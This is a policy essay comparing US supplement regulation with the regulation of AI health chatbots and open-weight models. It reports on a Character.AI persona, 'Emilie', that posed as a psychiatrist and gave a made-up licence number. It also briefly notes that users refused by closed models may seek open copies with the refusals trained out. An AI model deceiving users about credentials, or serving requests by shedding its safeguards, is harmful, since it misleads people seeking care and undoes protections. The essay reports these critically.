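The mould used to ferment red yeast rice, a dietary supplement, produces monacolin K, which is chemically identical to lovastatin, the active ingredient in Merck's cholesterol drug Mevacor. The FDA approved Mevacor in 1987. Pharmanex later sold red yeast rice capsules under the name Cholestin to promote healthy cholesterol levels. It did not have to show that the capsules were safe and effective before selling them, as Merck had been required to do for Mevacor.

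The FDA told Pharmanex in April 1997 that it considered Cholestin a drug, and made that decision final in May 1998. A federal court in Utah overturned the decision. The supplement law excludes an "article" that the FDA has already approved as a new drug, and the judge read "article" to mean a finished product, such as a Mevacor tablet, rather than the ingredient inside it.

In *Pharmanex v. Shalala* (2000), the 10th Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears appeals from Utah, reversed that ruling. It found the word "article" ambiguous and deferred to the FDA's reading, partly because the other reading would let a company find a natural substance identical to a drug's active ingredient, put it in a capsule and sell it as a supplement. The exclusion would then exclude almost nothing. The judges thought Congress had meant to stop sellers making an "end-run" around drug approval. Pharmanex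 argued that other supplement rules already protected the public. The court was not persuaded, because Pharmanex had no good reply to the FDA's point that those rules let the agency remove unsafe products from the market but not stop them from reaching it.

The case then went back to Utah to decide whether Pharmanex was in effect making and selling lovastatin. The FDA won (Harrison, *Capitol Comments*), and Natural Products Insider (2001) reported that Pharmanex had suspended US sales of Cholestin.

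Other companies kept selling red yeast rice. *Variability in strength of red yeast rice supplements purchased from mainstream retailers* (2017) analysed 28 US brands and found no monacolin K in two. In the other 26, the recommended daily serving contained between 0.09 and 10.94 milligrams. Prescribed doses of lovastatin start at about 10 milligrams a day, so one buyer might get a low dose of the drug and another almost nothing.

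Buyers can't learn the dose from the label, partly because of the FDA's position. *Red Yeast Rice* (Nguyen, Karl and Santini, 2017) reports that the agency considers monacolin K an unapproved drug and prohibits marketing products that state how much of it they contain. A seller who measures the dose and prints it therefore risks enforcement more than one who stays vague. The FDA stopped the best-known attempt to sell lovastatin as a supplement, but the products that remained are harder to use safely.

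This is good evidence of what sellers do, but much weaker evidence about buyers. *Red Yeast Rice Preparations* (2017) describes repeated advocacy of the supplement for patients who refuse statins (the family of drugs that includes lovastatin), can't tolerate the side effects, or ask for something "naturopathic". These reasons don't show how many people gave up a prescription for it. Some of these patients would otherwise take nothing for their cholesterol, and a supplement with a real dose might help them. Those who stopped a statin because of side effects are in a worse position, since they may be taking the same compound again without a doctor's supervision. Price is probably only a minor reason for choosing the supplement today, because generic lovastatin has been cheap for years.

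### The rule against turning drugs into supplements

The clause under which Pharmanex lost, known in the industry as "drug preclusion", is a direct attempt to block regulatory arbitrage. van Laack (2024), in *The National Products Association Challenges FDA’s Interpretation of the Dietary Supplement Exclusionary*, explains that Congress did not want a drug company to invest heavily in a substance and then be undercut by a supplement seller offering the identical product. Which use came first generally determines whether the clause applies, though the FDA can also issue a regulation allowing an excluded substance.

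When a drug is still in trials, the FDA uses the date it authorised them to decide whether the drug came before the supplement, but those authorisations are confidential. A supplement company can therefore spend years developing an ingredient without any way to find out that a drug trial has already barred it from sale as a supplement. Trade associations argue that the FDA should instead use the date the trials became public. As van Laack points out, the FDA's reading exposes supplement firms to the same risk of wasted investment that Congress was trying to protect drug firms from.

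One example is the dispute over NMN (nicotinamide mononucleotide), which the body uses to make a molecule that cells need for energy. Companies sell it as a supplement to people who hope to age more slowly. One firm, Metro International Biotech, was also developing it as a drug. In December 2021 its lawyer asked the FDA to take the clause "seriously" and protect companies like his from supplement competitors (Willis, 2021). Metro evidently expected customers to treat the drug and the supplement as substitutes, though a company with a drug to protect would make that argument whether or not many of them would switch.

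The FDA then changed its mind twice:

- In May 2022 it accepted a notice from SyncoZymes, a Chinese manufacturer, without objecting to NMN's status.
- In October it told another manufacturer that NMN could not be a supplement. In November Yeager (2022), an official in its supplement office, wrote to withdraw the earlier responses.
- In September 2025, after a petition and a lawsuit from the Natural Products Association, it decided that NMN could be a supplement after all.

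The agency's reasoning changed between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 it looked for the first date anyone could have sold NMN lawfully. That was February 2021, 75 days after a company filed the required notice, and the drug authorisation was already in place by then. Venable's *FDA Declares Nicotinamide Mononucleotide Is a Dietary Supplement* (2025) explains that in 2025 the agency asked only whether anyone had sold NMN in the United States before the authorisation, lawfully or not. The Natural Products Association's *Amid Pressure from NPA, FDA Declares NMN Lawful in Dietary Supplements* (2025) reports evidence of sales as early as 2017.

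This rewards the wrong behaviour. A company that filed its notice and waited 75 days would have been too late to keep NMN available as a supplement, and it stayed available to everyone because other sellers had gone ahead years earlier. Sellers of NMN must still make sure that a notice covers their ingredient. Venable also warns that a court could still rule that only lawful sales count, because judges no longer defer to agencies as the 10th Circuit did in 2000.

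None of these events depended on whether NMN is safe. The same is true of N-acetyl-L-cysteine (NAC), which companies have sold in supplements for more than 30 years even though it was a drug first. The FDA (2026) found no safety concerns with NAC and on November 16 proposed a regulation to allow it. This is the first time the agency has used its power to lift the exclusion, 32 years after Congress granted that power. In the meantime, the agency has mostly left sellers alone, so NAC has stayed on the market for years despite the formal rule.

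Representative Diana Harshbarger introduced the Dietary Supplement Innovation Act in Congress on September 10, 2026. *New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision to boost dietary supplement* (Daniells, 2026) reports that the bill would narrow the FDA's authority to exclude ingredients from supplements because of earlier drug research, set clearer criteria and let companies challenge the agency's decisions. In *Drug Preclusion*, Mister and Rigby (2026), who head two trade associations, support the bill because it deals with secret trial authorisations and with drugs that their developers have abandoned. In *Drug preclusion*, Fabricant (2026), who heads the Natural Products Association, opposes it because it would write the exclusion into the part of the statute that lists prohibited acts and aim it specifically at supplements. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes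 it first.

Supplement firms have good reason to want the secret date gone. But a narrower exclusion would also make it easier to sell a substance as a supplement while another company pays to test it as a drug, and fewer companies might then pay for the tests.

### Woebot and the wellness label

The nearest AI equivalent of the Merck and Pharmanex contest is in mental health. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, operated in more than 120 countries. It delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It used language processing to interpret what people typed but chose its replies by simple rules, which made its behaviour predictable.

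Woebot shut down while it was seeking FDA approval. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier reports, says this was partly because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a system and because rivals built on large language models were competing without seeking approval. According to the same paper, most companies that had earlier sought approval for other digital mental health products, such as video games for people with attention disorders, went bankrupt during the process or soon after.

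Woebot is the best AI example of regulation pushing products and buyers to the less regulated side, because it faced cost and delay while a substitute was exempt. But the case doesn't show how many users Woebot lost because of regulation. It might have lost the same users without FDA involvement, since the newer chatbots could talk about anything and Woebot's scripted replies must have felt stiff beside them. Regulation may not explain the bankruptcies either, because many health start-ups fail for lack of paying customers.

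Woebot was also more regulated than its rivals, but under medical device law rather than frontier rules. Medical device law depends on a product's intended use, and Woebot's rivals avoided it. Cooper and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a tool that people use for emotional support without approval under that law, though its developer is one of those that frontier rules cover most heavily. The same chatbot can therefore be closely regulated under one law and a lightly regulated substitute under another.

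Sellers do seem to choose their words with this in mind. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that many AI companies try to avoid the FDA by positioning their products as "general wellness" tools or as aids to clinicians that don't count as devices. Lawyers who advise such companies are well placed to know, but the article gives no count. It also describes a reason to seek FDA authorisation, which shows that a product has passed a reasonably rigorous review. Products without it may struggle to earn the same trust. Some makers of open-weight models have the same worry about being left out of the federal review.

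The evidence about buyers is mostly opinion. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 80 percent saw ChatGPT as "an effective alternative to therapy". People who think that could easily switch to it, but the survey doesn't show whether they gave up a therapist, passed over an authorised app or had no other help available.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

Buyers could plausibly switch from closed frontier models to open-weight ones wherever the open ones are much cheaper and nearly as good. To use invented numbers, suppose a closed model completes 85 percent of a company's coding tasks and an open-weight model completes 65 percent at a tenth of the cost.

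The open model in this example fails more than twice as often, so it would be a poor replacement where failures are serious or hard to spot. In much programming work they are easy to spot, because faulty code fails its tests. The company could give every task to the open model and send only the failed 35 percent to the closed one. If all tasks cost about the same to attempt, the bill would be roughly 45 percent of what it would be using the closed model for everything. Many customers will probably combine the two kinds of model in a similar way, and a count of customers who switched entirely would miss them.

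Frontier rules couldn't explain a price gap that large. A short, voluntary review and some duties to publish and report cost very little compared with training a frontier model, and they hardly change what a customer pays. Open models are cheap partly because any company can host them and compete for customers.

Customers have other reasons to prefer open-weight models. A hospital or a law firm can run one on its own computers, so confidential records never leave the building. A company can train the model further on its own documents, and nobody can withdraw or change the copy it has downloaded. That last advantage grew when the US government required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. A customer who switched for that reason would be responding to regulation, but out of concern about losing a product rather than about its price.

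Many people may well use open-weight models in place of closed ones, but nobody has shown that frontier rules are the reason. Stricter rules could have that effect. If the best closed models were six months ahead of the best open ones, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of that lead, and a six-month approval process would use up all of it. Developers could in principle escape the federal review by publishing their weights, but they would be giving away the product they sell to avoid a short, voluntary wait.

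The switching most likely to matter for safety may involve very few people. Someone whom a closed model refuses to help with a cyberattack has a strong reason to look for an open copy with the refusals trained out. That person would switch because of the safeguard itself, not price or privacy. Like the 800 users in the model above, such people would barely show up in a market survey, but their departure could undo much of what the closed model's safeguards had achieved.

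## Can policing claims take the place of testing products?

Woebot's rivals could skip FDA approval largely because they didn't describe their chatbots as treatments. Supplement sellers have had a similar option since 1994. They don't have to test whether a product works before selling it, but the law restricts what they can claim it does and requires them to have evidence for those claims.

Policing claims could protect buyers almost as well as testing products, provided that somebody checks the evidence and people use each product for the purpose its seller claims. Sellers could then claim only what they had proved, and buyers who wanted a proven product could look for one that came with a claim. But officials have struggled to check the evidence for supplements, and people routinely use chatbots for purposes that nobody advertised.

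### What a supplement seller may claim

A structure/function claim, such as "supports bone health", describes how a supplement affects the body's normal structure or function. A disease claim states or implies that a product diagnoses, treats, cures or prevents a disease, and generally makes the product legally a drug. The examples below come from FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002); CHPA (2021), a trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines and supplements; and *Structure/Function Claims Fail To Meet Federal Requirements* (2012), an audit by the health department's inspector general.

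| A supplement may claim | A supplement may not claim |
|---|---|
| "Mood support" | "Helps ease depression" |
| "Supports the immune system" | "Supports the body's antiviral capabilities" |
| "Curbs appetite to help with weight loss" | "Aid weight loss to treat obesity" |
| To help with "mild memory loss associated with aging" | To help with Alzheimer's disease |
| To maintain cholesterol that is "already in the normal range" | "Lowers cholesterol" |

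The FDA also considers the product's name, the pictures on the box and the rest of the labelling. The name "CircuCure" is a disease claim by itself, and a heart symbol usually is too. A statement that the product replaces a drug for a disease, or has fewer side effects than one, is also a disease claim. The agency concedes that it can't always clearly separate disease claims from other claims. For example, a supplement may claim to relieve "stress and frustration" because healthy people feel those things too, although the same words could describe treatment for an anxiety disorder.

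These rules govern the seller's wording, but buyers can still draw their own conclusions from it. Pharmanex sold Cholestin with the claim that it promoted healthy cholesterol levels, but people whose cholesterol is already healthy have little reason to buy such a product. Many of the most likely customers have high cholesterol, and they can easily read the permitted claim as the forbidden claim that the product treats their condition.

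### The evidence, the notice and the disclaimer

A company that uses a structure/function claim must already have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading. It must also notify the FDA of the wording within 30 days of first selling the product with that claim. The notice includes a signed statement that the company has evidence, but not the evidence itself, and the FDA can't compel the company to hand it over. In court, the FDA has to prove that the claim is false or misleading.

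The label must carry a disclaimer in bold type saying that the FDA hasn't reviewed the claim and that the product isn't meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A regulation requires the disclaimer on every panel of the label that has a claim, but the FDA acknowledged in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced this. It said it would stop expecting repeat disclaimers while it considers changing the regulation. Companies must still print the disclaimer once and link every claim to it. In May 2026 a trade association, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, petitioned for a rule confirming that one boxed disclaimer is enough. The placement hardly matters, but an inspector can check it by looking at the box, while checking the science behind a claim takes far more work.

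The FTC, which polices advertising, has stronger tools than the FDA. It requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. FDA's *Consumer Health Information for Better Nutrition Initiative* (2003) explains that this means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The FTC can also subpoena a company's evidence. The FDA lacks this power, so it has to build a case by searching the literature and consulting experts.

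In December 2022 the FTC replaced its advertising guide for supplements with one that covers all health-related claims (Covington, 2023). An app and a capsule that both claim to reduce anxiety now fall under the same guidance. Under the new guide, according to the law firm Cooley (2023), companies will generally need randomised, controlled trials in humans. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* objects that the earlier guide was more flexible and that the FTC is trying to redefine the law through guidance. The objection has some force, because guidance doesn't bind courts. But in 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC require a randomised trial before POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate juice treated or prevented disease, though it rejected a blanket requirement for two trials.

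If the FTC enforced this standard everywhere, much of the difference between supplements and drugs would disappear for any product that advertised a benefit, but it has far too few staff to do so. By its own count, the FTC brought just over 200 cases about health product advertising between 1998 and 2022, fewer than ten a year. In April 2023 it sent notices to about 670 companies warning that unsupported claims could lead to fines. A notice costs much less than a lawsuit and may deter some sellers, but it doesn't establish whether a claim is true.

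### Auditing the claims

The inspector general's audit is the most detailed federal check on how well these rules work. Investigators bought 127 supplements with structure/function claims, 67 for immune support and 60 for weight loss, from shops in five cities and online. They counted 378 such claims on the labels.

The makers of 119 of the products were asked for their evidence. They didn't have to reply, and they sent nothing for 47 products. For the other 72 they sent 1,624 documents, of which 557 were studies of people. Only 2 percent of those studies tested the actual product. The support for a green tea extract, for example, came from a study of people who drank brewed green tea. One company's evidence was a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper.

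The rules on wording and paperwork should have been easier to follow:

- Twenty-six products, or 20 percent, made disease claims. One label promised "a cure for every ailment".
- Nine products lacked the disclaimer.
- The FDA could find notices for only 21 of the 127 products, and 11 of those notices described claims that didn't match the label.

Companies may have sent the missing notices. The FDA kept paper copies in date order and scans that nobody could search by keyword, so it may have been unable to find them. Either way, the agency couldn't have used the notices to monitor the market.

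The audit's percentages describe the products the investigators bought, not the whole market, as the inspector general acknowledged. Nobody had a list of supplements from which to draw a random sample, and the audit covered only two types of product. The NPA complained in Nutraceuticals World (2012) that 127 products out of an estimated 29,000 was too small a sample to "smear the entire industry", but a random sample of that size would probably have put the 20 percent figure within about seven percentage points of the truth.

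The main finding that none of the 557 human studies met all four of the FDA's recommendations for good evidence also sounds worse than it is, because one recommendation is to consider the totality of the research, which no single study can do. About 84 of the studies were randomised, placebo-controlled trials, the kind the FDA considers best. The investigators didn't judge whether any of the claims were true. The most important result is the 47 products without evidence, because the government had no way of learning from their makers whether any evidence existed.

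The inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the authority to review companies' evidence, but the FDA agreed only to consider it. The inspector general doesn't appear to have repeated the audit, so these federal figures are 14 years old.

### How free-speech law limits claim rules

Restricting claims means restricting speech, which the First Amendment protects. This became a serious constraint in 1999, after two supplement marketers, Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, asked the FDA to authorise four health claims. Health claims link a substance to a lower risk of disease and, unlike structure/function claims, need the FDA's authorisation. One was that antioxidant vitamins "may reduce the risk of certain kinds of cancers". The FDA refused all four because it found no "significant scientific agreement" among experts that the evidence supported them.

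In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the FDA argued that consumers might not be able to tell preliminary claims from established ones, even with disclaimers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the agency, holding that it can't reject a potentially misleading claim unless it also reasonably determines that no disclaimer would fix the problem. The FDA later said it had no consumer research to show that disclaimers would fail.

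The court accepted that the FDA might ban a claim outright if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it. In 2002, however, a lower court read the ruling as requiring only "credible evidence" for a claim. The FDA now allows "qualified" health claims, which describe a possible benefit and then say how weak the evidence is. When the government asked for a rehearing, Judge Laurence Silberman of the D.C. Circuit stressed that the government had never argued that these supplements threatened anyone's health. Officials would presumably have a stronger case against a claim that led people to abandon a treatment they needed.

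The ruling makes claim rules a less dependable substitute for testing than they seem. A government that wants to stop a misleading claim may have to settle for a disclaimer, which people may not read. Requiring tests before a pill goes on sale raises much less of a speech problem, because a pill isn't speech. AI developers may be able to object to both kinds of rule on speech grounds, since a chatbot's output consists of words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat such output as protected speech, but that didn't settle the question for other courts.

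### Intended use and wellness apps

US law classifies health software by its intended use, much as it does capsules. Medical devices include products meant to diagnose or treat disease, and products meant to affect the body's structure or function without the chemical action of a drug. A general wellness claim, such as an offer to help with sleep or stress, is the closest equivalent of a supplement's structure/function claim. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's general wellness guidance takes a similar approach to other low-risk products. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, mainly to give more leeway to wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure for wellness purposes.

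Unlike supplement makers, makers of wellness apps don't have to notify the FDA of their claims or print a standard disclaimer. But the FDA doesn't have to accept a company's description of its product. Cooley explains that the agency can infer the intended use from the product's design, its distribution, and what the company writes or says about it. A disclaimer doesn't change the legal status of a product that is otherwise a device, and it may even be evidence that the company knew the law.

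In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Covington (2026) reads the agency's discussion paper as a sign that it won't create a separate standard of evidence for them. The law firm Katten points out that the paper isn't even draft guidance. The paper defines these products as devices in which generative AI is integral to how they work, so it starts from products that already count as devices and leaves open the harder question of which chatbots do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the agency to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition out of the framework.

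The discussion paper also describes a problem for wrappers. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), many of these devices run on general-purpose models from other companies, and those companies vary in how much they disclose. A firm that admits its app is a medical device may therefore have to prove the safety of a model it can't fully inspect, which gives it another reason to call the app a wellness product.

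So far, this market has almost no regulated products. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiply. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices, according to *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026). The total was about 1,200 when the agency's device chief discussed it in late 2025, and none of those devices used AI for mental health.

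### Are health chatbots medical devices?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask it to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this statement shouldn't decide the matter, because the FDA can consider how customers actually use a product. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. Martin and Peile argue that if the company leaves ChatGPT Health able to answer someone who wants a diagnosis, diagnosis is part of the design. A single device function could be enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Christopher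 Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Payne he thinks Congress clearly gave the FDA authority over such chatbots and that the agency is choosing not to use it.

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues against regulating mental health apps such as Ash and Wysa as medical devices. These apps offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises, and their makers don't claim to treat any condition. Apps that do claim to treat one, such as Rejoyn for depression, are already regulated as devices. According to the article, the FDA's registration fee is $11,423 a year, and the required studies and reports would probably cost more. It argues that these costs would make cheap support harder to get when millions of Americans can't find a mental health professional.

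The cost argument is serious, given what happened to Woebot and the other companies that sought approval. But the article weakens its own legal case. To show that chatbots help people, it cites a trial in which one called Therabot reduced depressive symptoms by 51 percent. If reducing the symptoms of depression is the main benefit, then treatment is a fair description of what the product does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these products have nothing to do with disease.

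Martin and Peile's argument has the opposite problem, since it could cover almost anything. Search engine companies also know that people use their products to look up symptoms. When the FDA revised its intended-use rule in 2021, it added that it wouldn't infer a new use for an approved product solely because the maker knew doctors were using it that way. That wording doesn't protect an unapproved chatbot, but it suggests the agency is reluctant to rely on a maker's knowledge alone.

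A product's design is better evidence of what the company intended. If a company builds a chatbot to ask about symptoms, compare the answers with a user's health records and suggest likely conditions, it is hard to believe that the company didn't intend diagnosis. A chatbot that offers general tips on stress is different, and a general-purpose assistant that answers medical questions among thousands of others probably is too. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Payne that without more guidance from the FDA, it is hard to predict which products would count as devices. The agency declined to tell Payne whether chatbots posing as doctors fall under federal regulation.

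### Enforcement over AI claims

Ordinary consumer protection law works reasonably well when an AI company makes a specific claim in an advert. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53 percent accurate on general text in independent testing.

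States have brought similar cases in health care. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate.

The FTC has had more trouble challenging what a product could produce than what its seller promised. In 2024 it accused Rytr of offering an AI writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set aside its order against the company, finding that the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements.

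In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in a case that tests whether a chatbot's own words can break the law. The company runs Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. A state investigator had searched the site for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a character described as a doctor of psychiatry, with about 45,500 user interactions. When the investigator reported feeling sad and tired, the chatbot suggested depression and offered an assessment. It also gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number.

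Pennsylvania forbids people without a medical licence from practising medicine or presenting themselves as licensed. The state therefore doesn't need to prove that Emilie's advice was bad. Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat has a disclaimer saying so. The company also didn't write the character. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer, told Payne that the case raises the question of how far a developer must police what its users make.

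Some states have written laws for this situation. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using professional titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It covers a system's advertising and its "functionality", so a company can break the law through what its chatbot tells a user. Delaware has banned AI systems from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse".

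### What counts as a claim when the product talks?

Supplement makers send the FDA the text of each claim. Because a supplement's label is fixed, an official can read it once and know what every buyer saw. That system couldn't work for a chatbot, which can make a different claim in every conversation, including claims its maker may never see.

Policing a chatbot's claims requires a good deal of product testing, because a company that wants to comply with a law like AB 489 has to find out how often its chatbot makes forbidden claims. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. Suppose each has one conversation a month, and the chatbot falsely claims a medical licence in one of every 10,000 conversations. It would make about 2,000 false claims a month, but an investigator who ran 1,000 test conversations would still have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The investigator would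 need about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

AB 489 addresses false claims to a title, such as a chatbot saying "I am a licensed psychiatrist", but not the quality of the chatbot's advice. Harmful advice is the larger problem, and it would remain even if every company complied. Telling someone "You can stop taking those tablets" could hurt them whether or not the chatbot has claimed a title. A company could train its model never to claim a licence and change nothing else, just as a supplement maker can delete a disease claim from a label and keep selling the same capsule.

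The false title still matters because people are more likely to follow advice they think comes from a doctor. But it probably matters less for a general-purpose chatbot, which people may trust because it answered their earlier questions well. Claim rules depend on sellers needing to make health claims to attract people who want help with their health. Supplement sellers mostly do, because a capsule with no stated benefit is hard to sell, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't need to advertise medical advice for people to ask for it.

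Officials could treat every answer a model gives as a statement by the company, which would bring medical advice within the rules on intended use. That makes sense for a chatbot that speaks for a business. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. But under the same approach, any general-purpose model that answers a question about a headache could count as a medical device. Developers might then make their models refuse all health questions, which would block good advice as well as bad.

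Utah has tried regulating what a chatbot does. It lets a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, and requires a doctor to oversee the renewals in the initial phase. The state's medical licensing board wants the programme stopped, and Gerke thinks it probably violates federal device law. Unlike a rule about titles, the doctor's review gives the state a way to learn whether the chatbot makes good decisions, even if the programme turns out to be illegal.

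### Models that come without claims

Claim rules are weakest against modified models that people give away. Someone who uploads an altered model with no description hasn't made a claim that the FTC can ask them to support, or stated the purpose that medical device law depends on. Users can still learn what the model is good for from strangers on a forum.

Supplement law has a similar gap. Under DSHEA, articles and book chapters about an ingredient that shops display don't count as product labelling if they are balanced, promote no particular brand and are kept separate from the products. A customer can read that a herb may help with arthritis and then buy a bottle whose label doesn't mention the disease.

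Many uploaders describe their models, and a page that offers a "medical assistant" is some evidence of intended use. But if officials acted against such descriptions, uploaders could delete them and leave the models online. Users would know less about what they were downloading, like buyers of red yeast rice whose sellers avoid printing the dose. Officials would have more success with a company that builds an app on the model and advertises it, because that company has customers and a reputation to protect.

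A rule against deception also can't do much about accurate claims. If someone removes a model's refusals and advertises the copy as one that will answer anything, the copy is dangerous because the claim is true.

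## Do buyers know which products have been checked?

Rules about claims protect buyers only if buyers understand the claims and know whether anybody has checked them. In most surveys, between a fifth and a half of American adults believe that the government approves or tests supplements before sale. Doctors know more about some of the rules, but many make similar mistakes.

### What consumers believe

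For Consumer Reports' *Supplements* (2022), the research organisation NORC interviewed 3,070 adults from a panel that represents the US population. Respondents judged each statement in a list true or false, or said they didn't know.

| Statement | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Don't know | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA has tested supplements for safety | 34% | 42% | 24% | False |
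| The FDA has tested supplements for effectiveness | 28% | 47% | 25% | False |
| Makers don't need FDA approval before selling supplements | 51% | 22% | 27% | True |
| The law requires scientific evidence for benefit claims on packaging | 37% | 36% | 27% | True |
| Makers must tell the FDA about serious side effects reported to them | 44% | 24% | 32% | True |

Half of the respondents knew that makers don't need approval, but only 42 percent disagreed that the FDA had tested supplements for safety. Some people may know that no approval is necessary and still assume the agency has tested the products. The wording could also explain part of the gap. People tend to agree with survey statements, and agreeing was correct on approval but wrong on testing.

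Some respondents were too suspicious. More than a third didn't think the law requires evidence for benefit claims, although it does. They may have been thinking of what companies do in practice, and the inspector general's audit partly supports that view of companies.

The share who are wrong is higher in Amway's *2024 Habits and Healthspan Survey* (2024). Amway, which sells supplements, hired the polling firm Ipsos to question 1,000 adults aged 18 to 70 online, and 47 percent believed that the FDA approves supplements. The respondents had volunteered for online polls, so they probably represent the country less well than NORC's panel does. The share also depends on whether a survey counts people who don't know. Of the Consumer Reports respondents who gave an opinion, 45 percent thought the FDA had tested supplements for safety.

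Supplement users don't seem to know more than non-users about how the government regulates supplements. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a survey of 3,500 adults about weight-loss and herbal products. Almost 49 percent of supplement users wrongly agreed that a government agency must approve such products as effective before sale, compared with 45 percent of non-users.

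People also seem more likely to expect the government to stop dangerous products than useless ones. Among US soldiers surveyed in *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, 30 percent believed that the government requires all supplements to be safe, but only 4 percent believed that it requires them to work. Those who believed the first were partly right, because selling a supplement that poses an unreasonable risk is illegal. But they may have wrongly assumed that somebody checks supplements before they are sold.

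### What doctors know

Doctors' knowledge matters because patients act on their advice. In the Consumer Reports survey, 45 percent of people who had ever taken supplements said a doctor's recommendation was one of the reasons they started.

In 2006, 335 physicians, most of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), took an online course and test at 15 American hospital programmes. *Doctors Flunk Supplement Quiz*, by Cosgrove, reports that they averaged 59 percent on the rules for supplements. A third didn't know that supplements can go on sale without FDA approval, and 60 percent didn't know that they should report bad reactions to the agency. *Medical Residents' Knowledge of Dietary Supplements*, by Ashar, Rice and Sisson, also reports that only 57 percent of the group knew that the herb kava had been linked to hepatitis. Only 15 percent knew that St John's wort can lower levels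 of cyclosporine, a drug that stops transplant patients from rejecting their new organs.

Azar, Neola and colleagues repeated part of this test at a Washington hospital in 2023 (*Knowledge Gaps and Educational Interventions in Dietary Supplement Regulations Among Resident Physicians*, 2025). They invited all 100 internal medicine residents, and 56 replied. The average score was 43 percent, well below the 2006 result, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The researchers kept only four of the earlier questions and added one about independent certification, which only four residents got right. On the four older questions, the average was about 52 percent. The new test also covered one hospital, while the earlier one covered 15 programmes. Doctors' knowledge may therefore not have declined, but there is no sign that it improved.

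Three-quarters of the residents knew that supplements don't need FDA approval, but only 36 percent knew that makers don't have to prove safety before sale. A few of the others may have been thinking of the safety evidence that makers must send the FDA for some new ingredients, but most had probably learned the phrase "not FDA approved" without understanding what it implies. The disclaimer on supplement labels gives ordinary shoppers little more than that phrase, so they may not understand what it implies either.

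Doctors scored higher after a short lesson in both studies. The physicians in 2006 averaged 91 percent after an online tutorial. At the Washington hospital, residents averaged 75 percent after reading a brochure or watching a slide presentation, but only 29 took the second test, and they may have been the most interested. Neither result shows how much doctors remember a year later. Supplement makers also can't give every customer a ten-minute lesson.

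### Does the disclaimer change anyone's mind?

A supplement label with a structure/function claim must carry a disclaimer that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed 11 studies of how people respond to this disclaimer. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's summary, people mostly didn't notice it or said it hadn't changed their view of the product. When experimenters randomly assigned people to see products with or without the disclaimer, the two groups' opinions of the products differed little. Many people still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it hadn't.

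One reason in the same review, according to the medical marketing trade magazine MM+M, is that many consumers dismissed the disclaimer as legal wording that protects the company. The magazine also reports that FDA approval did make people think a product was safer, so labels can apparently increase trust much more easily than they can reduce it.

Other research has reached similar conclusions. Marketing professors Karen France and Paula Bone studied 359 people and concluded that neither the claims nor the disclaimers were working as courts, Congress and the FDA intended (Nutraceuticals World, 2006). Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reviewed experiments on many kinds of product. They found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers benefit consumers, and some disclaimers had the opposite of their intended effect.

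However, when the FTC tested adverts for foods and supplements, it found that qualifying language could significantly change what people took from a health claim. That language described how strong the science was for a particular claim, which is more informative than a notice that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. In an FDA experiment on similar wording, disclaimers on supplement labels had mixed effects, and some led people to rate the evidence as stronger. This may be because most US consumers think such wording rates the product's quality rather than the evidence for the claim, according to research cited in *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products*.

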